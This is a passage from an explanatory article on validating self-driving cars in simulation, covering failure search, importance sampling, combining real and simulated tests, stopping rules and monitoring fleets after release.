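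They compared SimFusion with three other set-ups in more than 27,000 test runs, covering two driving systems and three scenarios, including a pedestrian crossing the road. SimFusion found on average 2.1 times as many failures, confirmed in the detailed simulator, as a search that used only that simulator, and it made 31% fewer detailed runs. It found 1.6 times as many as a search assisted by an emulator like those used in calibration. Choosing between the simulators at random did not produce the same gains, so the classifier's choices contributed to them. But SimFusion uses the detailed simulator as its ground truth, and they did not check the failures on a physical car.

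### Crashes that no controller could avoid

A search that can move a pedestrian at will may run the pedestrian into the car. Corso, Du and colleagues (2019), in *Adaptive Stress Testing with Reward Augmentation for Autonomous Vehicle Validation*, ran the standard method on two cars approaching two pedestrians at a crosswalk. The pedestrians caused all 25 failures it found. Typically, the leading car stopped well before the crosswalk and a pedestrian then ran at it.

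The probability term in the reward does not prevent this. It ranks failures against each other, so if the controller handles ordinary pedestrians well, the most probable remaining failure may be unavoidable. The ranking also depends on the probability model. Lee and colleagues judged that their model made sudden dives towards another aircraft too likely, because it left out the early warnings that pilots receive about nearby traffic.

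Corso and colleagues tried two changes. In a simpler scene with one pedestrian, they counted a collision only if the car had broken the Responsibility-Sensitive Safety rules for more than a set share of the run. The search then found cases such as a car failing to stop for a pedestrian because of sensor noise. In the original scene, they added a reward for failures that differed from those already found. Of the 25 results, four were incidents with a pedestrian in which the car was at fault, and six involved one car coming too close to the other. Pedestrians still caused the other 15.

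The blame rule also has a gap, because it counts a response as improper only once a collision is imminent. A car that approached a parked van too fast can therefore escape blame, as it can under Waymo's NIEON benchmark. A simple avoidability filter based on braking distance has the same weakness. For the example car at 10 m/s on a dry road, the filter would discard collisions with pedestrians who step out less than 7.1 m ahead and keep those from 7.1 to 10.1 m, where a faster response might have helped. But at 7 m/s the same car could have stopped within 5.6 m, so driving more slowly would have avoided some of the discarded collisions.

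Plausibility filters remove movements that could not happen or almost never would. For example, a pedestrian who goes from standing still to 2.5 m/s in a tenth of a second would have to accelerate at 25 m/s², more than twice the acceleration of a falling object. *Synthetic versus real* (Song, Bensoussan and Mousavi, 2025) cites work that checks whether manoeuvres are physically feasible, accounts for a scenario's probability, or removes scenarios whose starting conditions make a collision unavoidable. It adds that unavoidable collisions can still be relevant to testing. Engineers may want to know, for instance, whether the car at least slowed down. Labelling such cases is safer than deleting them, especially if the filter's limits come from recordings with few emergencies.

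### Comparing generated crashes with real ones

Song and colleagues also compared 1,049 collisions from DeepScenario, a set of scenarios generated by random and guided search, with 282 real collisions involving cars in autonomous mode, which the companies testing the cars had reported in California.

| Share of collisions | Real | Generated |
|---|---|---|
| In rain | 5.0% | 49.2% |
| In the dark, with street lights | 32.6% | 49.6% |
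| Rear-end | 63.5% | 41.4% |
| Side swipe | 17.4% | 34.6% |
| With a pedestrian | 0.4% | 10.1% |

The rain figures differ mostly because the generator used rain and clear weather equally often. The real figure may be low because the companies did little testing in rain, so it does not show that rain is harmless. The generated crashes also involved different driving software from the real ones. The table is therefore weak evidence about what causes crashes, though it gives good reason not to treat frequencies in a generated set as real-world frequencies.

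The two sets looked more similar when compared by individual scenario. After duplicates were removed, 17 of the 24 generated types exactly matched a real one. However, the comparison used only five labels (weather, light, road surface, road condition and type of collision), so two rear-end crashes on a dry road in daylight count as identical even if one car braked for a child and the other for no reason. The seven types without a match could be artefacts, or they could be hazards that had not yet occurred in California, which a search is supposed to find.

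### Requiring failure in more than one simulator

Another way to remove artefacts is to keep only failures that occur in several simulators. In *Two is Better Than One*, Biagiola, Stocco and colleagues (2023) did this with a method they called digital siblings. They searched each of two general-purpose simulators for roads on which a lane-keeping network left its lane, ran each set of roads in the other simulator, and reported a failure only where both agreed. The combination predicted failures in a digital twin, a simulated copy of a 1:16-scale car, better than either simulator alone. This was still a comparison between simulations.

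Searching in each simulator separately can waste time on roads that defeat the network in only one of them. *Simulator Ensembles for Trustworthy Autonomous Driving Systems Testing* (Sorokin, Biagiola and Stocco, 2025) describes MultiSim, which runs every road in two simulators during the search and favours roads where both results are bad and similar. The researchers counted a failure as valid if it also occurred in all five reruns in a third simulator. On average, 70% of MultiSim's failures were valid, compared with 65% for digital siblings and 47% for searches in one simulator. Part of the gap between MultiSim and the single-simulator searches comes from the validity test, because failures found in one simulator had to recur in both of the others, while MultiSim's had to recur only in the third.

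The results behind the average also vary widely. With the simulators BeamNG and Donkey, searches confirmed about 23 failures each for one network and 16 for another, and 98% of the failures checked were valid for each network. For a third network, the same pair confirmed only four failures per search, and about a quarter were valid. Pairing BeamNG with Udacity raised the valid share for that network to 80%, but an engineer would not know in advance which pair to choose.

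Errors that the simulators share weaken this check, just as they weaken tests of a trained controller in a second simulator. If each of two simulators gives a false alarm in 10% of safe scenarios for unrelated reasons, both will do so in only 1%, but if the false alarms have a common cause, the figure stays at 10%. Donkey and Udacity both use the Unity game engine and treat the car as a rigid body. The researchers also gave all three simulators the same sunny asphalt road on green grass, so no combination of them could reveal a failure caused by rain.

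Requiring both simulators to agree also discards real failures. If each simulator independently reproduces 80% of them, both reproduce only 64%. The loss may be worst in borderline cases, since a classifier trained on MultiSim's results predicted that the simulators would disagree mostly in the area between the regions where the network passed and those where it failed. Engineers can save these cases for a track test instead of dropping them.

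### Failures that do not repeat

Repeated runs of the same scenario in the same simulator can also give different results, which engineers call flakiness. *On Determinism of Game Engines used for Simulation-based Autonomous Vehicle Verification* (2021) found significant variation between CARLA runs with identical starting conditions and events. *Delta Debugging for Cyber-Physical Systems with Flaky Test Executions* (2026) lists physics calculations, image rendering and programs running in parallel among the causes. On a busy computer, a braking command may arrive one frame late. At 10 m/s and ten frames per second, that adds 1 m to the stopping distance, so a car that normally stops 0.9 m short of a pedestrian would hit them.

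Estimates of how common flaky tests are vary widely. *Machine Learning-based Test Selection for Simulation-based Testing of Self-driving Cars Software* (2022) reports that 1% to 5% of its test cases were flaky. *Detecting and Mitigating Flakiness in REST API Fuzzing* (2026), a paper on testing web services, cites a study by Osikowicz and colleagues in which a third of driving scenarios run in CARLA were potentially flaky.

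Search makes the problem worse because it collects bad results, including those that are bad by chance. Suppose a search runs 500 scenarios that the car would otherwise barely pass, and a late frame turns 2% of them into collisions. If the search also finds five repeatable failures, ten of the fifteen failures it reports are false. A lucky pass steers the search away from a real weakness.

The obvious remedy is to rerun every failure, but too strict a rule for keeping failures can discard important ones. MultiSim keeps a scenario only if it fails five times out of five. A scenario that fails half the time has only a 3% chance of doing so, and would nearly always be rejected. If a real car would hit a pedestrian in half of such encounters, that is a serious fault.

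Engineers therefore need to find out where the variation comes from. They can fix the random seeds, which determine the simulator's random choices, and make the simulator wait for the controller at every step. Adaptive stress testing with tree search depends on runs being repeatable in this way, because it returns to a promising point by replaying the seeds that led there. If the results still vary, the controller may be making random choices. If the variation disappears, the cause was probably timing, but the failure may still be real, because the car's onboard computer may also deliver commands late. Engineers can measure how often it does.

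## Estimating how often the controller will fail in use

To estimate the failure rate in real use, engineers have to combine how often each scenario occurs with how often the controller fails in it. The number of failures found by a search is not enough, because a search could find 30 in a day whether a car would meet one of them every week or once a century.

### Exposure and conditional failure

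Exposure is how often a scenario occurs in real use, for example per million kilometres. If Eᵢ is the exposure of scenario i and θᵢ is the probability that the controller fails when that scenario occurs, then

failure rate = Σ Eᵢ·θᵢ,

where the sum runs over every scenario in the ODD. Here is a made-up example with three scenarios:

| Scenario | Times per million km | Probability of failure | Failures per million km |
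|---|---|---|---|
| Car ahead brakes suddenly | 2,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 0.02 |
| Car cuts in closely | 500 | 1 in 10,000 | 0.05 |
| Pedestrian steps out from behind a van | 10 | 1 in 50 | 0.20 |
| Total | 2,510 | | 0.27 |

The pedestrian accounts for 0.4% of the encounters but about three-quarters of the failures. In *On the Need for a Statistical Foundation in Scenario-Based Testing*, Zhao, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues (2025) use the same sum but replace each scenario's frequency with its share of encounters, which gives the probability of failure per randomly chosen scenario. Op den Camp and de Gelder also multiply each term by the severity of its consequences, so that a scraped bumper counts for less than a death.

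Engineers estimate exposure from recorded driving, ideally a continuous stream of data from a large fleet. They estimate the failure probabilities mostly in simulation, but they also need recordings to sample each scenario's parameters at their real frequencies. If a fifth of the combinations in a test grid end in a collision, that doesn't mean the failure probability is 20%, because the grid tests each combination once, however rare or common it is.

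Exposure is often least certain for the scenarios that matter most. If a team has recorded ten pedestrians stepping out in a million kilometres, the 95% confidence interval for the true frequency is 4.8 to 18.4 per million kilometres. This scenario could then contribute from 0.10 to 0.37 failures per million kilometres to the total, and running more simulations would not narrow that range.

Exposure also depends on the controller. A car that slows down near parked vans and stays out of other drivers' blind spots will get into fewer conflicts than the human-driven cars in the recordings. *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part I* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) simulates whole trips through traffic, so that the controller's driving affects which conflicts arise.

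### The cost of plain sampling

The simplest way to estimate a failure probability θ is to draw n scenarios at their natural frequencies, run them and divide the number of failures by n. This estimate has a standard error of √(θ(1 − θ)/n). Dividing by θ gives the relative error, which for small θ is

relative error ≈ 1/√(n·θ).

The expected number of failures is n·θ, and a relative error of 10% requires about 100 failures. If the controller fails once in 100,000 encounters, that takes about 10 million runs. At a minute per run, they would take 19 years on one computer or a week on a thousand. Halving the error requires four times as many runs.

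### Importance sampling

Importance sampling makes dangerous scenarios more common in the simulator and then corrects for having done so. Let p(x) be the probability of scenario x in real use and q(x) its probability in the simulator. The estimate is

θ̂ = (1/n)·Σ I(xᵢ)·p(xᵢ)/q(xᵢ),

where I(x) is 1 if the controller fails in scenario x and 0 if it doesn't. If the simulator makes a scenario 100 times as common as it really is, each failure in that scenario counts as a hundredth of a failure. The expected value of the estimate is Σ q(x)·I(x)·p(x)/q(x). The q(x) cancels, which leaves Σ p(x)·I(x), the true failure probability.

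Suppose the controller fails once in 100,000 encounters and all the failures lie in 1% of encounters, such as those with a pedestrian close to the road. Within that 1%, it fails once in 1,000 encounters. Sampling only those encounters gives every failure a weight of 0.01, and about 100,000 runs produce the 100 failures needed for a 10% error. Plain sampling would need 100 times as many runs.

The cancellation works only if q(x) is above zero wherever a failure is possible. If the controller also fails in one in a million of the remaining encounters, the true rate is about 1.1 in 100,000, and an estimate that leaves them out is about 9% too low. More runs would narrow the error bars but would not correct this bias.

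An obvious precaution is to use some of the runs, say 10,000 of the 100,000, for ordinary encounters. There is a 99% chance that these produce no failure and the estimate stays about 9% too low. In the other 1% of cases they produce one, and its weight of 9.9 raises the estimate to about ten times the true value. The estimate is now right on average over many repeats, but a team that does this once will get a wrong answer.

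Testing ordinary encounters without seeing a failure doesn't help much either, because the resulting 3/n bound is 30 times the whole estimate. To show that these encounters contribute less than one failure in a million, the team would need about 3 million runs without a failure, which would eliminate most of the saving. The large savings therefore depend on another reason to believe that the excluded encounters are safe, such as a distance at which a collision is physically impossible.

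Methods that learn where to sample can miss failures in the same way. *Safe cross-entropy-based importance sampling for rare event simulations* (2025) describes a test problem with three separate failure regions. One adaptive method failed to find the third, and its estimates were clearly biased. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026), which deals with language models, warns that the estimate can collapse if the new sampling distribution rarely produces some failures that are fairly likely in normal use, even if it produces many more failures overall.

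The share of runs that fail under a modified distribution is also a poor estimate of how often the controller will fail in use, unless the weights are applied. Warner, Eddy and colleagues (2026), in *Importance Sampling and PCA for Finding Failures in Commercial Autonomous Vehicles*, simulated a car cutting in front of a commercial self-driving truck and added errors to the car's position as the truck's system perceived it. With errors drawn at random, 2,000 runs produced no collisions. After training on 1,000 runs, adaptive stress testing caused collisions in 94.6% of 300 new runs, and a generative model trained to produce varied failures caused them in 3.1%.

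Neither percentage estimates how often the truck would crash. Even a weighted version would not, because the researchers set the error sizes at the limit a safety specification might allow instead of measuring a real sensor. They also warn that adaptive stress testing tends to settle on a single failure pattern, which would make it a risky basis for importance sampling.

### Estimating crash rates over whole trips

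On a whole trip, other drivers make thousands of decisions, and the weight is the product of p/q over all of them. If the simulator alters many decisions, a few runs can get very large weights and dominate the estimate. In *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles* (2023), Feng, Sun and colleagues kept the weights manageable by altering very few decisions. Their simulated drivers behaved normally except at selected moments, when a neural network set the probability that one of them would make a hostile move, such as cutting in.

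Ordinary reinforcement learning works poorly on this kind of problem because almost every moment of driving is uneventful and gives the network nothing to learn from. In a related task, where the network only had to cause crashes, ordinary training made no progress, but the network learned when the researchers discarded the 99.3% of time steps in which no crash was close.

One study tested a driving model on 400 m stretches of two-lane highway, using traffic trained to be hostile. The car crashed about 20,000 times as often as in normal traffic, but after weighting, the estimated crash rate agreed with the one from normal traffic. Estimating the rate to within 30% took about 91,000 tests with this method, compared with 190 million with plain sampling. One version of the training gave an estimate that was too low, even though it produced more and more crashes as training went on.

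Feng and colleagues call their estimates unbiased, meaning that the expected result matches that of their normal simulated traffic. That traffic came from recordings of human drivers, and the simulation varied only the road layout and the other vehicles, so the estimates leave out crashes caused by, for example, weather. The researchers also drove a real car among virtual traffic on two empty test tracks, where 156 tests on one and 117 on the other were enough for the same 30% precision. Using a real car made its movements realistic, but the crash rate still depended on how the virtual drivers behaved.

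Later work by the same group applied the approach to Autoware Universe, an open-source driving system, in a simulated copy of the University of Michigan's test track. *TeraSim* (2025) estimated Autoware's crash rate at 4.16 per 1,000 miles, about 2,000 times the human rate. *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, October 2026) reported 3.01 per 1,000 miles from about 3,500 laps, or 1,000 times the human rate. The estimated crash rate fell by only 28%, but the ratio halved because the human benchmark also rose, from 1.86 to 3.00 crashes per million miles.

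Both estimates leave out perception failures, because the researchers gave the software the true positions of everything around it. They also depend on how realistically the simulated humans make mistakes. In the 2026 simulation, drivers sometimes fail to notice a neighbouring vehicle for a while, and Liu and colleagues adjust how often each kind of mistake happens until the mix of crashes matches real statistics. The simulated humans crashed 2.93 times per million miles, close to the real 3.00, but some of this agreement may come from the fitting. The agreement is also little evidence of how people would react to an automated car that stops in the middle of a junction, as Autoware sometimes did.

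Liu and colleagues also tested the software separately on 14 basic skills, and it passed six. When a pedestrian crossed the road away from a crosswalk, the software hit them in 79% of tests. That figure can't be used as θ in the exposure sum, because the researchers chose cases from different levels of danger, included more from the most dangerous level, and did not weight the results by how often such cases occur.

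### Combining real and simulated tests

Importance sampling estimates the failure rate in the simulator. To estimate performance in reality, engineers can run a few real tests and use the simulator to make the estimate more precise, with a statistical method called control variates.

Suppose a car passes 100 pedestrians in real tests, with an average clearance of 2.0 m. Simulations of the same 100 encounters give an average of 3.1 m, and simulations of 100,000 encounters drawn from the same kind of driving give 3.0 m. The simulator overstates the clearance, but its results suggest that the 100 real encounters were easier than average by 0.1 m, so a better estimate of the real average is 1.9 m.

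In general, the estimate is

μ̂ = F̄ − β·(Ḡ₁₀₀ − Ḡ),

where F̄ is the average of the real results, Ḡ₁₀₀ is the simulated average for the same encounters, Ḡ is the simulated average over all encounters, and β sets the size of the correction (1 in the example). If the simulator adds a metre to every clearance, both simulated averages rise by a metre and the difference stays the same. More generally, the two simulated averages have the same expected value when both sets of encounters come from the same distribution. The correction is then zero on average, however biased the simulator is.

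The gain depends on the correlation ρ between real and simulated results. With the best β, and with Ḡ known exactly, the variance of the estimate falls by a factor of 1 − ρ², so n paired tests are worth

n/(1 − ρ²)

real tests without a simulator. At a correlation of 0.8, 100 real tests are worth about 278. At 0.3, they are worth only about 110. If the team estimates Ḡ from 1,000 extra simulations instead of knowing it exactly, the 278 falls to about 239.

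Luo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Sim2Val*, used this method to estimate the average distance to the nearest vehicle at intersections. They had 138 real driving events, a simulated reconstruction of each one and 781 further simulated events. The correlation between the real and simulated distances was 0.995, and the estimate was as precise as one from 807 real events alone. This is close to the method's maximum of 919 (138 + 781), because even with perfect correlation, each further simulated event can add no more precision than a real one.

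For a four-legged robot following speed commands, the correlation between simulated and real errors was only 0.07, and using the simulator reduced the variance by 0.3%. The researchers then used 40 of the 200 real runs to train a network that predicted the real error from the simulated error and the command. This increased the reduction to 6%, equivalent to adding about 13 real runs.

Some real tests can't be repeated in simulation. *X4Val*, a follow-up by Luo, Watson and colleagues (2026), replaces the paired simulation with a neural network that predicts the test result from easily collected information, such as a photograph of the starting scene. The network can learn from simulations or from data collected with older software versions or in other countries. Its errors don't bias the estimate as long as the team corrects for them using real tests that the network wasn't trained on. The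 largest reduction in variance was 38.4%, which makes an estimate from 200 tests as precise as one from about 325 tests without the network, although that experiment used a detailed simulation in place of real tests.

*Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators* (2025) applies a similar method to robot arms. One version also calculates a confidence interval from the real trials alone, which limits the loss of precision if the simulator is uninformative.

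As with conformal prediction, the real tests and the scenarios used for the simulated average must represent the driving the team wants to know about. Suppose the simulator is accurate on dry roads but overstates the clearance by 1 m in rain, and it rains during 10% of driving. If all the paired tests take place on dry roads, they won't reveal the simulator's error in rain, and with β = 1 the estimated average clearance will be 0.1 m too high. Test teams often deliberately choose difficult or interesting scenarios, and Luo and colleagues acknowledge that this breaks their assumption.

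Control variates also do little for rare crashes. If none of the 100 real tests ends in a crash, the real results are all zero, so the team cannot measure their correlation with the simulated results and has only the 3/n bound. The method works better for measurements that vary from test to test, such as clearance, but the average clearance does not reliably indicate how often clearance reaches zero.

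### Why more simulated runs do not remove model error

Zhao and colleagues split the difference between a simulated estimate and a real one into three parts:

θ̂_sim − θ̂_real = (θ̂_sim − θ_sim) + (θ_sim − θ_real) + (θ_real − θ̂_real).

Hats mark estimates, and θ_sim and θ_real are the true failure rates in the simulator and in reality. More simulated runs bring θ̂_sim closer to θ_sim, and more real tests bring θ̂_real closer to θ_real, but only improving the simulator narrows the gap between θ_sim and θ_real. Suppose a car fails once in 100,000 encounters in simulation and three times in 100,000 in reality. Ten million simulated runs estimate the simulator's rate to within 10%, and a billion estimate it to within 1%, but both estimates are only about a third of the real rate.

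Small modelling errors can have large effects on rare events. Suppose a car crashes whenever its perception error exceeds four standard deviations of the simulated errors. If errors follow a normal distribution, this happens about 3 times in 100,000 in simulation. If the real errors are 10% more spread out, it happens about 14 times in 100,000 in real use. Comparing typical errors might not reveal the difference.

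Zhao and colleagues propose checking how closely the simulated failure rate matches the real one before relying on the simulator, and illustrate this with an invented example. A car has 17 near-misses in 500 real scenarios (3.4%) and 45 in 2,000 simulated ones (2.25%). The team wants 95% confidence that the two rates are within two percentage points of each other, but the calculation gives only 83%. Doubling the simulated runs raises this to 91%, mostly because the new runs happen to have a higher near-miss rate. If the simulated rate had stayed at 2.25%, confidence would have risen only to 84%, because most of the uncertainty comes from the 500 real tests.

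In the example, the team then improves the simulator until it passes the check, and runs 50,000 simulated tests. These put the simulated failure rate between 2.7% and 3.0%. Allowing two percentage points either way for model error gives a range of 0.7% to 5.0% for the real rate. The 500 real tests alone gave a range of 1.8% to 5.0%, so the simulated tests did not narrow it.

A tighter allowance would help, but justifying one requires more real tests. The example also reuses the 500 real tests after the improvement, and a fair check would need new ones. An allowance of two percentage points is too large to be useful for crashes that happen once in 100,000 encounters, because it is 2,000 times the crash rate. In the abstract of the published version, Zhao and colleagues call this kind of reasoning a first step.

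### Scenario tests or mileage

Teams also test to find and fix faults, and the choice of scenarios matters differently for that purpose. Zhao and colleagues compare scenario-based testing, which gives each category of scenario a set number of tests, with mileage testing, in which scenarios occur at their natural frequencies on real or simulated roads. They judge each method by the failure probability that remains after the team fixes the faults it found, assuming that each fix works and creates no new fault.

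Suppose a controller has one fault, which causes a failure in 1% of the encounters in one category. The team has 100 categories and enough time for 10,000 tests. Scenario-based testing gives each category 100 tests, so it misses the fault with probability 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%. The result for mileage testing depends on how common the category is:

| Category's share of encounters | Failure probability before testing | Chance that scenario tests miss the fault | Chance that mileage tests miss it |
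|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1 in 100,000 | 37% | 90% |
| 10% | 1 in 1,000 | 37% | Less than 0.01% |

The faulty category makes up 1% of the tests in scenario-based testing. Scenario-based testing therefore does better than mileage testing when the category makes up less than 1% of encounters, and worse when it makes up more. The common fault also causes 100 times as much harm as the rare one if testing misses it.

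The number of faults a team fixes is a poor measure of progress. Zhao and colleagues cite a study of large IBM systems in which more than 60% of the faults would each cause a failure only about once in 5,000 years of use. A team could fix hundreds of faults like these without making the product noticeably safer.

### Deciding when to stop

Many teams stop testing when they reach a target for coverage, but a coverage score doesn't translate into a failure rate. The safety standard ISO 21448 includes a rule based on distance, which *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (2025) gives as

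distance = −ln(α)/A,

where A is the acceptable rate of hazardous behaviour and α is the accepted chance of passing a system whose true rate is A. For α = 5%, this is the 3/n rule again. The test fails if any hazardous behaviour occurs before the car has covered the distance. The rule is valid only if the route sufficiently covers both known and unknown hazardous scenarios, and the team has to argue separately that it does.

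Another approach is to test each category until its failure probability is known to within a set margin, as in *Risk Assessments for Evasive Emergency Maneuvers in Autonomous Vehicles* (2026). One of the paper's formulas gives about 18,400 tests per category for a margin of one percentage point with 95% confidence. To be 95% confident that the estimates for 100 categories are all within that margin, a team would need about 41,500 tests in each.

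The right margin depends on the scenario. In the table at the start of this section, an error of one percentage point for the pedestrian changes the total by 0.1 failures per million kilometres. For a car braking ahead, which happens 2,000 times per million kilometres, the same error changes the total by 20.

Zhao and colleagues argue that the stopping rule should depend on residual risk, meaning the failure rate that could remain after testing, and on how much of that risk the assessors will accept. A team can estimate an upper limit on this rate by putting pessimistic values for exposure and failure probability into the sum, then adding allowances for model error and for scenarios missing from the list.

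By this calculation, recording more driving would reduce the uncertainty more than any number of extra simulations of a car braking ahead. If the controller passes 100,000 simulated runs with the braking car, its failure probability could still be 3 in 100,000. That would contribute up to 0.06 failures per million kilometres, so further runs can lower the limit by at most 0.06. The pedestrian's contribution ranges from 0.10 to 0.37 because the team has recorded only ten such events. If the team records ten times as much driving and finds 100 events, the range narrows to between 0.16 and 0.24, provided that exposure doesn't change after release.

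## Preparing for changes after release and detecting those that were missed

A car's estimated failure rate applies only while the traffic, weather, car and software stay as they were when the team made the estimate. After release, any exposure or failure probability in the sum can change, and the simulator that supplied the probabilities can stop matching reality.

| What changes | Example | What the team has to do |
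|---|---|---|
| Known scenarios become more or less frequent | A rainy season, or a city with more cyclists | Reweight: recalculate the sum with the new exposures |
| The controller or its hardware changes | New prediction software, or a different camera | Retest: rerun the scenarios with the new version |
| A new kind of scenario appears | Delivery robots start crossing the road | Extend the list, then build and run the new scenarios |
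| The simulator no longer fits | Worn brakes, or drivers who have learned that robotaxis give way | Recalibrate, validate again and rerun the affected tests |

A single decision can require all four tasks. If a company moves its cars from Phoenix to a city with snowy winters, rain becomes more common, snowploughs have to be added to the scenarios, the simulator needs values for grip on snow, and winter tyres count as new hardware. Because reweighting takes minutes and the other tasks can take weeks, teams may be tempted to treat every change as a change in frequency.

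A controller can fail when it is moved to a new place, even if the simulator is accurate. Lambertenghi and colleagues use the term "domain shift" for differences between datasets, such as training and deployment data, and distinguish it from the reality gap. The model-car experiments described earlier had both problems. The network that steered from camera images failed in an unfamiliar room, and the simulator did not predict the failure.

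### Looking for changes before release

Engineers can prepare for a new city by comparing its ODD with the old one. They drive there with people at the wheel, count how often each listed scenario occurs, and recalculate the sum with the new exposures. In the earlier example, pedestrians stepping out from behind vans accounted for 0.20 of the 0.27 failures per million km. If they step out five times as often in the new city, they contribute 1.00 and the total rises to 1.07. Such large adjustments are realistic, since Waymo found that some encounters differed in frequency by a factor of 50 between San Francisco and the Phoenix suburbs.

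Reweighting only works for scenarios the team has already tested. If something happens in the new city that never happened in the old one, the team has no failure probability to reweight. The same scenario label can also cover different situations in the two cities. For example, "cyclist overtaking on the right" may describe a commuter in one city and a delivery rider on a fast electric bike in the other.

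Engineers can predict some changes from weather records, school terms, and schedules of roadworks and public events. CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents* reports that Waymo's difficulties in San Francisco have included traffic disruption during the Fourth of July fireworks, which happen on the same date every year. For hardware changes, a contract can require the maker of a lidar or a tyre to send samples before changing the product, so that engineers can measure the new version before any car in the fleet carries it.

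Exercises with experts can identify possible changes that have no scheduled date. In one format, the participants imagine that the car has caused a serious accident a year after release, and each writes down how it happened. Road crews, police officers and firefighters are useful participants because they know about procedures that a software team may never have seen. The team still has to estimate how often each scenario would occur.

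When engineers plan a change to the controller, they can use change-impact analysis to decide which scenarios to rerun. They identify every part of the software that uses the output of the part they are changing, then every scenario whose result depends on any of those parts. New brake pads, for example, affect scenarios with hard braking. New software for predicting what other road users will do affects almost every scenario, so the safest choice is to rerun the whole set.

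### Reweighting for rain

Suppose a car fails once per million km in dry weather and 20 times per million km in heavy rain. If 5% of its driving takes place in heavy rain, the total is

0.95 × 1 + 0.05 × 20 = 1.95 failures per million km.

At 20% heavy rain, it becomes

0.80 × 1 + 0.20 × 20 = 4.8 failures per million km.

The controller is as good as before in each kind of weather, but overall it now fails about two and a half times as often. The team can calculate this before the rain arrives and decide when to restrict the service. If a share r of driving is in heavy rain, the rate is 1 + 19r failures per million km, so a limit of 3 allows heavy rain in up to about 10.5% of driving.

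The calculation assumes that the figure of 20 is still correct. If that figure came from short showers, it may be too low for a tropical storm that floods the road.

A scenario can also become harder to handle because it becomes more common. In December 2025, a power cut left traffic signals dark across much of San Francisco. Waymo (2025) explained that its cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop but may occasionally request a confirmation check. They crossed more than 7,000 dark signals on the Saturday of the power cut, but so many requests came in a short time that a backlog formed, and some cars waited long enough to add to the congestion.

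Delays can grow suddenly once requests exceed what the support team can handle. Suppose the team can answer 40 requests a minute. At 30 requests a minute, cars wait very little. At 60 a minute, the backlog grows by 20 every minute, and after half an hour a new request joins a queue of 600 and waits 15 minutes. Reweighting would predict that twice as many requests cause twice as many delays. A simulation of one car at one dark signal would also miss the problem, because the answer would always arrive promptly. Revealing it would require simulating the fleet and its support staff together.

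### Setting an alarm on the number of failures

Forecasts will miss some changes, so the team also needs a way to notice them afterwards. The obvious way is to count failures. If failures occur independently and the team expects λ of them over some distance, the probability of seeing exactly k is given by the Poisson distribution:

P(k) = λᵏ·e^(−λ)/k!.

Over 2 million km, the car in the rain example should have 3.9 failures at 5% heavy rain and 9.6 at 20%. The team might raise an alarm at nine or more failures, or choose a lower threshold:

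| Alarm threshold | Chance of a false alarm (still 5% rain) | Chance of catching the change (20% rain) |
|---|---|---|
| 9 or more failures | 2% | 62% |
| 7 or more failures | 10% | 84% |

With the threshold at nine, the team has a 38% chance of missing a change that more than doubles the failure rate. Lowering the threshold to seven reduces that chance to 16% but makes false alarms about five times as common.

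How much this matters depends on the size of the fleet. The US regulator NHTSA noted in 2025 that Waymo's cars were driving about two million miles a week, which is 2 million km every four or five days. The operator of a fleet that size soon gets another chance to catch a missed change, but would also have one or two false alarms a year at the higher threshold. A trial fleet of 20 cars, each driving 300 km a day, would need 11 months to drive 2 million km. For failures a hundred times rarer, such as very serious crashes, each check would need 200 million km, which would take even the large fleet more than a year.

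The 2% chance of a false alarm also assumes that failures are independent, but real ones often come in groups. One badly marked set of roadworks can make several cars fail in one night. If every failure in the example came in a group of three, nine failures would mean only three incidents. The chance of a false alarm would rise to 14%, while the chance of detecting the change would stay at 62%. Engineers can avoid this by counting incidents instead of individual failures, but they then have to decide which failures belong to the same incident.

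A single failure of a kind that the team believed it had ruled out is good reason to doubt the estimate. If the team expected 0.01 such failures over the period, the chance of seeing even one would be only about 1% if the estimate were correct.

### Near-misses and changes in the input

Near-misses provide an earlier warning because they are more common than failures. Suppose the car has 50 near-misses for every failure, in both dry weather and rain. Over 200,000 km, a tenth of the distance used above, the team would expect 19.5 near-misses at 5% heavy rain and 48 at 20%. An alarm set at 30 near-misses would go off less than 2% of the time at 5% heavy rain and more than 99% of the time at 20%. A fleet driving two million miles a week would cover that distance in under half a day.

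The weak point is the ratio of 50 to 1, which a change may alter. An update might help the car notice most pedestrians sooner but occasionally make it fail to detect one at all, so near-misses would fall while collisions rose. A car that fails to detect a pedestrian may also record no near-miss, because its software has no record of the pedestrian. Near-misses based on the distance to other road users also leave out some hazards, such as floodwater on an empty road.

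Input-shift monitors don't wait for anything to go wrong. They compare what the cars encounter now with what they encountered during testing. One common measure, the population stability index, sorts driving into categories and calculates

Σ (qᵢ − pᵢ)·ln(qᵢ/pᵢ),

where pᵢ is the share of driving in category i during testing and qᵢ is its share now. The index is zero if nothing has changed. When heavy rain rises from 5% to 20% of driving, it is 0.23.

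A larger index does not necessarily mean greater danger, because the formula contains no failure probabilities. Suppose lanes closed for construction rise from 0.01% to 0.1% of driving, and the car fails 5,000 times per million km in them. The index is 0.002, less than a hundredth of the value for rain, but the failure rate rises by 4.5 failures per million km, compared with 2.85 for the change in rain. The monitor would also react to harmless changes, such as a bus company repainting its fleet. Weighting each category by its failure probability helps with the categories the team has tested, but not with a hazard that has no category.

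Monitoring thousands of cars doesn't always provide thousands of independent observations, because heavy rain in a city falls on every car there. Suppose each day has a 5% chance of heavy rain that lasts all day. A team that raises an alarm at five or more rainy days in a 30-day month will have a false alarm in about 2% of months. If the chance of rain rises to 20%, the alarm will catch the change in 74% of months. The team can therefore detect today's rain at once and reweight for it, but may need a month or more to learn that the service area's climate differs from the forecast, however many cars are on the road.

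Input monitors also cannot detect any change in how the controller responds to its input. If an update makes a car respond badly to a familiar kind of vehicle, the sensor data look the same as before, and the fault shows only in the car's behaviour.

### Checking that the simulator still fits

A simulator can become outdated so slowly that no single measurement looks wrong. For example, as brakes wear, a car's deceleration might fall from 7 to 6.9 m/s². That adds 0.1 m to the stopping distance from 10 m/s, which is hard to see if the distance varies by 0.2 m from one stop to the next.

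A running total, known as a cumulative sum or CUSUM, detects small errors that persist. Let e be the real stopping distance minus the one the simulator predicts. After each stop, the engineer updates the total C:

new C = max(0, old C + e − k).

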